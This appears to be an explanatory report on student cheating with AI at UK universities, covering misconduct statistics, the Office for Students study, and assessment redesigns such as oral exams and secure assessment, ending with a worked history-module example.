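The student can appeal within the university, usually on grounds such as unfair procedure, new evidence or an excessive penalty. If the appeal fails and she studies in England or Wales, she can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, normally within 12 months of the university's final decision. The Adjudicator considers whether the university followed fair procedures and reached a reasonable decision. It cannot overrule academic judgement, such as the mark an essay deserves, but it can recommend that the university reconsider the case or pay compensation. Students in Scotland and Northern Ireland can complain to their public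 services ombudsman instead.

These protections may be weaker in practice than they sound. Wonkhe reviewed misconduct procedures and found fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. The growing reliance on admissions of guilt is a particular concern. An admission ends a case quickly, but a frightened student may confess to using AI in a way the rules allowed, or accept a small penalty to avoid a hearing.

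### What misconduct counts measure

The latest broad count of proven cases comes from The Guardian, which sent freedom of information requests to 155 universities and received replies from 131. Those universities recorded nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). Oneindia's *CheatGPT?* reported that early figures from the same investigation suggested about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024–25.

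Students admit to much more AI misuse than is proven. In YouGov's poll of home undergraduates in summer 2025, 3% said they had submitted a graded piece created entirely by AI without editing it. That is 30 per 1,000, four times the rate of proven cases of AI misuse of every kind. YouGov asked about students' whole time at university, while the count of proven cases covers one year. But even if each of these students had done this only once in two years, there would have been 15 such submissions per 1,000 students a year, twice the proven rate.

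A case enters the count only if someone notices the work, reports it, proves the allegation and records it as involving AI. A rise in cases could therefore mean more cheating, greater suspicion among markers or better records. *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (Times Higher Education, 2024) found that suspected cases had risen up to fifteenfold at some universities, but that record-keeping was patchy and detection inconsistent. The University of East Anglia confirmed 1,473 cases of misconduct between 2019–20 and 2024–25, but said in *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* that it could not identify those involving AI without reading every file.

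Recorded plagiarism has fallen as AI cases have risen. According to The Guardian's *Revealed*, confirmed plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and early figures pointed to about 8.5 in 2024–25. Adding the AI cases gives a total of about 20 per 1,000 in 2023–24 and 16 the following year. Some students may have switched from copying to AI, and some universities may have categorised similar offences differently. Since AI use is harder to prove than copying, the lower total does not mean that there was less cheating.

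Durham's figures are more recent but even less informative about behaviour. Its central discipline committee has received no AI cases since 2023/24, although the university had about 21,150 students in 2024/25. The figures exclude any cases that departments may have dealt with themselves. They do not show that Durham's students have stopped misusing AI, just as hundreds of cases at another university would not show that its students are the least honest.

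### Undeclared use as students report it

In Coursera's 2024 survey, 10% of UK students admitted to submitting AI-generated work without disclosing it, compared with 24% of students across the five countries in 2025. The 2025 UK figure is missing from both UK releases and from the UK pages of the full report. Coursera published a figure for Saudi Arabia (25%), so it presumably has one for the UK. If each country counts equally, the four countries other than Saudi Arabia, including the UK, average about 24%, but that average gives almost no information about the UK alone.

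Comparing 10% with 24% therefore does not show that undeclared use more than doubled in the UK. Undeclared use is also not always misconduct. A Durham handbook from January 2025 let departments choose a policy that allowed AI without acknowledgement. A student in such a department could follow the rules and still truthfully tell Coursera that she had not disclosed her use.

In the YouGov poll, 15% of UK students had used AI to create some or all of a graded piece. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025) reports that between 41% and 58% of those who had done so, depending on the type of use, considered it unacceptable. This suggests that roughly 6% to 9% of all students had used AI in a way they considered wrong.

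The Edinburgh Napier survey asked AI users what they would do if their instructions prohibited it. Times Higher Education reported that 67% would not use it for any part of the assessment, while 5.2% admitted to using AI most of the time or always when they knew it was forbidden. If those percentages apply to the 68% of respondents who used AI for study, the 5.2% amounts to about 3.5% of all students. The true share is probably higher, because some students will have concealed such use.

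Students seem to overestimate their universities' ability to detect AI-written work. In the YouGov poll, 66% thought a university would probably catch someone who submitted work created entirely by AI, whereas Reading's markers flagged 6% of such scripts. That belief may deter some students from cheating, but it will weaken if they see classmates get away with submitting AI work.

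## How assessment is being changed

An unsupervised essay is evidence of what a student knows only if the student did the thinking. Suppose two history students each get 65 for an essay on the gold standard. One spent three weeks reading and working out an argument, while the other gave the question to a chatbot and tidied up the result. Both marks count equally towards a degree, and neither lecturers nor AI detectors can reliably tell the essays apart. As more students use chatbots this way, employers can learn less from either mark.

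Villena draws a harsher conclusion in *Verifiable judgment*, arguing that if a machine can produce so much assessed work, the assessments were probably poor measures already. This has some merit, since Wonkhe also found that the gap between submitting work and understanding it predates AI, and that the design of assessments is widening it. But an essay can be a good test as long as students have to do the reading to write one, so AI may have undermined some assessments that used to work.

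AI has improved since Coursera's fieldwork in October 2025. By late 2026, a student can give the coursework brief, marking criteria and a reading list to an AI agent (a system that carries out a long task in many steps) and have it search for sources, write the essay and revise it. According to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026), AI can complete most of the assignments in an introductory university course on AI. Even in 2023, the AI-written scripts in the Reading trial scored higher on average than those written by real students.

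In December 2025, 65% of students told HEPI that the way their institution assessed them had "changed a lot in response to generative AI", up from 56% in the previous survey. Chance would rarely produce a rise of more than about four points. The question did not specify the type of change, so the 65% could include both students who now sit more exams and students whose coursework now requires AI. First-year students had been at university for only about a term, so they had little basis for comparing their assessment with what came before.

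Universities still assess a lot of unsupervised work. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) describes freedom of information requests that researchers sent to 120 UK universities in 2024. Of these, 78% used remote online exams for marks that counted. Only 10% of institutions had someone watch students online during all such exams, and 70% planned to keep using unsupervised ones. More than 90% of students said they had written take-home essays for assessment. The exam figures are now two years old. Newton and Draper note in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* that this kind of exam was associated with high levels of cheating before chatbots could answer the questions.

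### The regulator's study

The government promised in a white paper to help the Office for Students assess AI's effect on the integrity of degrees. The regulator published its findings on 11 November 2026 with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. The Office for Students says the findings draw on conversations with over 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September.

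The researchers held round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews, mainly with people at English institutions. McVitty reports that 91 of the participants were students or student representatives. This was not a representative survey, and people who volunteer to discuss AI with a regulator are probably more interested in it than most. The study can therefore identify problems, but it cannot show how common they are or whether they are the same in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

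The Office for Students found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge or skills being tested. It also found that AI detectors are unreliable, that students are often unclear about the rules, and that a university usually cannot prove whether a student followed them. A ban on AI in a take-home essay therefore relies on students' honesty.

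EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that some participants described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and earned marks similar to those of students who worked unaided. These accounts are second-hand, but they help explain why other students told the researchers they felt pressure to use AI. Some saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade, even when they doubted it would help them learn.

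The regulator mainly advises universities to make more use of secure assessment, meaning exams, presentations and other tests held under conditions that prevent or control the use of AI. It considers this "often" the most effective approach, because it gives a university good reason to believe the work is the student's own. It also supports coursework that includes AI, provided the task still tests what the course is meant to teach. Josh Fleming, its strategy director, called more bluntly for "far greater use of AI-free assessment".

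EconoTimes reports that the regulator may act where evidence shows that a university is not meeting its requirements. The regulator can attach conditions to the university's registration, fine it, or suspend its access to grants and student support funding. It does not seem eager to do so, as Fleming and his co-author at Advance HE wrote on the day of publication that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation. McVitty accepts that the regulator has to remind universities that they are responsible for standards, but thinks they need advice on how to redesign assessment more than advice on what to achieve.

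### What each design can prove

A closed-book exam shows what a student can remember and work out alone in two or three hours. The university has to provide halls, invigilators and separate rooms for some disabled students. If the questions are predictable, students can prepare answers with AI beforehand, as Freeman warned in Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments*. Students learn something by memorising AI-written essays, but probably not how to construct an argument.

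Oral questioning tests whether students can explain and defend their work. It can follow a presentation or be a viva on submitted work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on oral exams in computing and identifies two recurring limits: examiners' hours grow with the number of students, and examiners are consistent only if they follow a script.

An oral exam may also reward confident speakers. For *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, Wright and Ji (2026) consulted academics at five UK universities. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey said of departments that had introduced presentations and oral exams, "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it." Examiners at the London School of Economics try to mark how students think rather than how well they speak, but students who have never had to argue aloud may still struggle to show what they know.

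Supervised writing is a compromise between an exam and an essay. Students might spend a day in a computer room with their notes and a set of articles, but without AI. They have time to plan, redraft and use evidence, so staff can judge their writing better than they could from an exam. Few universities have enough computers to do this for every module at once, and students can still bring in an AI-generated plan unless staff check their notes.

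Lecturers can also ask for a record of how an essay developed, such as notes, drafts and the document's version history. These are easy to collect, but reading them for 100 students takes a long time. Students can also easily fake them by retyping AI text slowly or asking AI for a rough first draft. A record that staff help to create is more convincing. Wright and Ji report that on one master's programme at Manchester, students' responses to supervision count towards their assessment, and supervision logs record about five hours of conversation per student. Few undergraduate courses could give each student that much time. Schools face a similar problem with coursework. The head of England's exams regulator told MPs that having teachers sign detailed statements about how pupils had completed their work would not remove the risk, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used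 by students to cheat*.

Some tasks require students to use AI and disclose how. An economics student might have AI write a forecast, then find the errors herself and defend her corrections. This can show whether she can direct and check the software, a skill many employers want, but at home she can ask AI to find the errors and write the disclosure. The university has to give everyone access to the same tools, and HEPI recommends letting students practise before they are assessed.

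The Open University has recommended realistic tasks, such as role-plays and reflections on the student's own job, saying they are harder for AI to answer well. Current systems can write a convincing role-play and invent a plausible incident at work, so these tasks are now secure only if someone can check the details or question the student about them.

The last design combines open and secure tests across a course. The University of Bath uses what the Office for Students calls a "two lane model": an assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free environment or assumes that students will use AI. Interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities, summarised by Wonkhe (2026), suggest that others are moving the same way, replacing "traffic light" systems, which label each task by how much AI it permits, with a choice between open and closed. That makes sense, because universities can't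 enforce partial limits on AI when students work unsupervised.

Bath's approach does not settle how much of a degree should be assessed securely. If 80% of the marks come from open tasks, a student could earn most of her degree with AI. Someone also has to look at the assessments across all modules together, or a student could face five oral exams in a fortnight and write no long essay all year.

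### Redesigns that universities have tested

Most published tests are of oral questioning in computing and engineering. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, examined 58 students at George Washington University in small groups over two days. The students wrote code live and explained their reasoning, and could use documentation and, under supervision, AI. This shows that two lecturers can examine a fairly large class in person, although a module with 300 students would need about ten days at the same rate.

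Teaching assistants can share the work of giving oral exams. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* describes research by Reckinger and Reckinger in which assistants did this in courses with hundreds of students. Students from different demographic groups reported positive experiences, and their stress fell after the first exam. This supports giving students a practice oral exam before one that counts.

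Other researchers have replaced the human examiner with AI. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), students on a university course answered questions from AI software in 16-minute dialogues about programs they had submitted. The scores distinguished between students whom the course's own tests could not separate. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with the students' performance across their degree.

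This is what one would expect if AI had written much of the code and the dialogue revealed who understood it. The scores could also partly reflect how well students express themselves, which would help them in other modules too. The researchers next plan to compare the software's marks with those of human examiners, which would help to settle this.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes an oral exam at New York University's business school. The system questions each student about their own work. Three language models then mark the transcript separately, and each revises its marks in light of the others' assessments. The researchers call their paper a field report, not a controlled study. Agreement between the three models would not prove that the marks were right, because similar models can make similar mistakes. Coursera has a direct interest in this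 kind of redesign because it has its own AI viva.

Pisan tried a broader redesign at the University of Washington Bothell. He removed exams from his course, required students to use AI, and assessed them through in-class exercises, reflective writing and a team project that they had to defend. The students endorsed a "Student Bill of AI Rights", which required him to complete any AI-generated assignment himself before setting it. Some still objected to AI-generated course materials. Pisan had only one cohort and no comparison group, so the course illustrates one approach a lecturer can take but doesn't prove that it works.

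None of these tests covers a history or law degree, where students have to sustain an argument over thousands of words. The best evidence for exams is indirect. After ChatGPT's release, grades in writing and coding courses in Texas rose where homework counted for a lot, but hardly rose where exams made up most of the grade.

### The debate over exams

In August, the think tank Policy Exchange called for universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately" and return to in-person assessment. Phil Newton, the Swansea University neuroscientist who wrote its report, argues that the current system punishes students who follow the rules, because they get lower marks than students who cheat and then have to compete with them for jobs. He also suggests that employers have to run extra tests because they cannot rely on degrees.

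Three months later, Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the regulator was urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reported the response of Kelly Coate, provost of the private Richmond American University London, who said pushing a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do. She considers such assessment a poor test of students' skills.

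Coate's objection is about validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, a reply to Policy Exchange, accepts that an exam hall can confirm who is taking the test but argues that an exam may still measure memory rather than understanding. The association, a professional body, would prefer to secure remote assessment with identity checks, online invigilation and controlled access to resources. Its members include technology companies that could benefit from this, although it is right that a university can supervise students outside an exam hall.

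Exams can test more than memory if students have to interpret a source or data they have not seen before. They should also be compared with coursework as students do it now, not as they did it in 2021. Although a three-hour exam is a narrow measure of a historian's ability, an essay written by AI does not measure the student's ability.

Another objection is that exams are unfair to some students. *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI* (Woon, 2025) describes universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, moving towards more inclusive assessment to reduce awarding gaps, the differences in results between groups of students. Time limits can be especially hard on disabled students, some of whom also rely on AI to organise their ideas or get started. Universities can offer extra time, rest breaks, a computer or a different format, and the regulator wants secure assessments to be accessible. These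 adjustments work best when staff plan them from the start, which is difficult if a department switches to exams in a hurry. But unsupervised coursework is also unfair if honest students get lower marks than those who let AI do the work.

Staff time is a stronger argument against oral exams than against written ones, because every viva needs an examiner in the room, while marking a script takes no longer than marking an essay. Universities that are cutting posts will find it hard to provide enough examiners, and an examiner who has to question 30 students in a day may not treat the last as fairly as the first.

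In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Chris Rust (2026) disputes that the regulator asked for a return to traditional exams. He points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, when describing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which also includes other practical options. He argues that scrapping coursework would undo decades of reform, and that assessment has more than one function. The "formative" work in his title is work that helps students learn, whether or not it counts towards their final mark.

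Rust is right about the regulator's report, since AI-free assessment includes presentations and practical tests, and the regulator also supports coursework that uses AI. But Fleming's call for "far greater use" of AI-free assessment implies that universities should rely less on take-home essays for marks.

For subjects like history, the most serious objection to replacing essays with exams is the loss of extended writing. A two-hour exam cannot test whether students can plan a long essay, change their minds halfway through and reorganise the evidence. HEPI recommends that universities keep teaching essay writing, partly because some students already rely on AI for it. Universities could keep the essay but give it less weight or none. Students may then put less effort into it, unless a later conversation or exam depends on what they learned from writing it.

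### One module before and after

A second-year history module on Britain between the wars, for example, might have 60 students who write a source commentary and a 2,500-word essay at home, with AI forbidden in both. A redesign could keep the essay but shift more of the mark to work that staff can observe.

| Part of the module | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source commentary | 30%, written at home | 30%, two hours under supervision, on an unseen source |
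| 2,500-word essay | 70%, AI forbidden | 40%, AI allowed if declared |
| Conversation about the essay | None | 30%, 15 minutes with two examiners |
| Share of the mark earned out of staff's sight | 100% | 40% |

The bottom row uses a measure from *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026). The study used 36,357 US syllabuses to calculate the share of each course's grade that came from work students could do with AI and without the instructor watching.

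Suppose one student has AI do all her coursework. Under the old design she gets 70 for both pieces and finishes with a first. Under the new one she still gets 70 for the essay, but only 40 each for the commentary and the conversation, so her overall mark is 52. A classmate who works unaided and earns 62 for everything would finish eight marks behind her under the old design and ten ahead under the new one.

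A weak student can still pass under the new design. With 70 for the essay, she would need an average of only 20 on the other two parts to reach the pass mark of 40. The department could prevent this by requiring a pass in the supervised work as well.

If the examiners take five minutes to agree each mark, the assessments take 20 hours, or 40 hours of staff time. With 300 students, they would take 200 hours of staff time. Using one examiner and a recording would halve the staff time, but a student who appealed would have only one person's judgement to challenge. The department could instead question students in small groups, as Barba and Stegner did, but quiet students might get less chance to speak.

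Students would also need practice. The lecturer could have them write a commentary on an unseen source in one seminar and explain their essay plans to each other in another, with feedback on both. A student with dyslexia might have extra time for the commentary, and one with a stammer might answer the examiners' questions in writing in the same room.

A student could still have AI write her essay, study it carefully and defend it well in the conversation. She would understand why Britain left the gold standard, but the examiners would not know whether she could have developed the argument herself. To find that out, the department would need a longer piece of supervised writing elsewhere in the degree.
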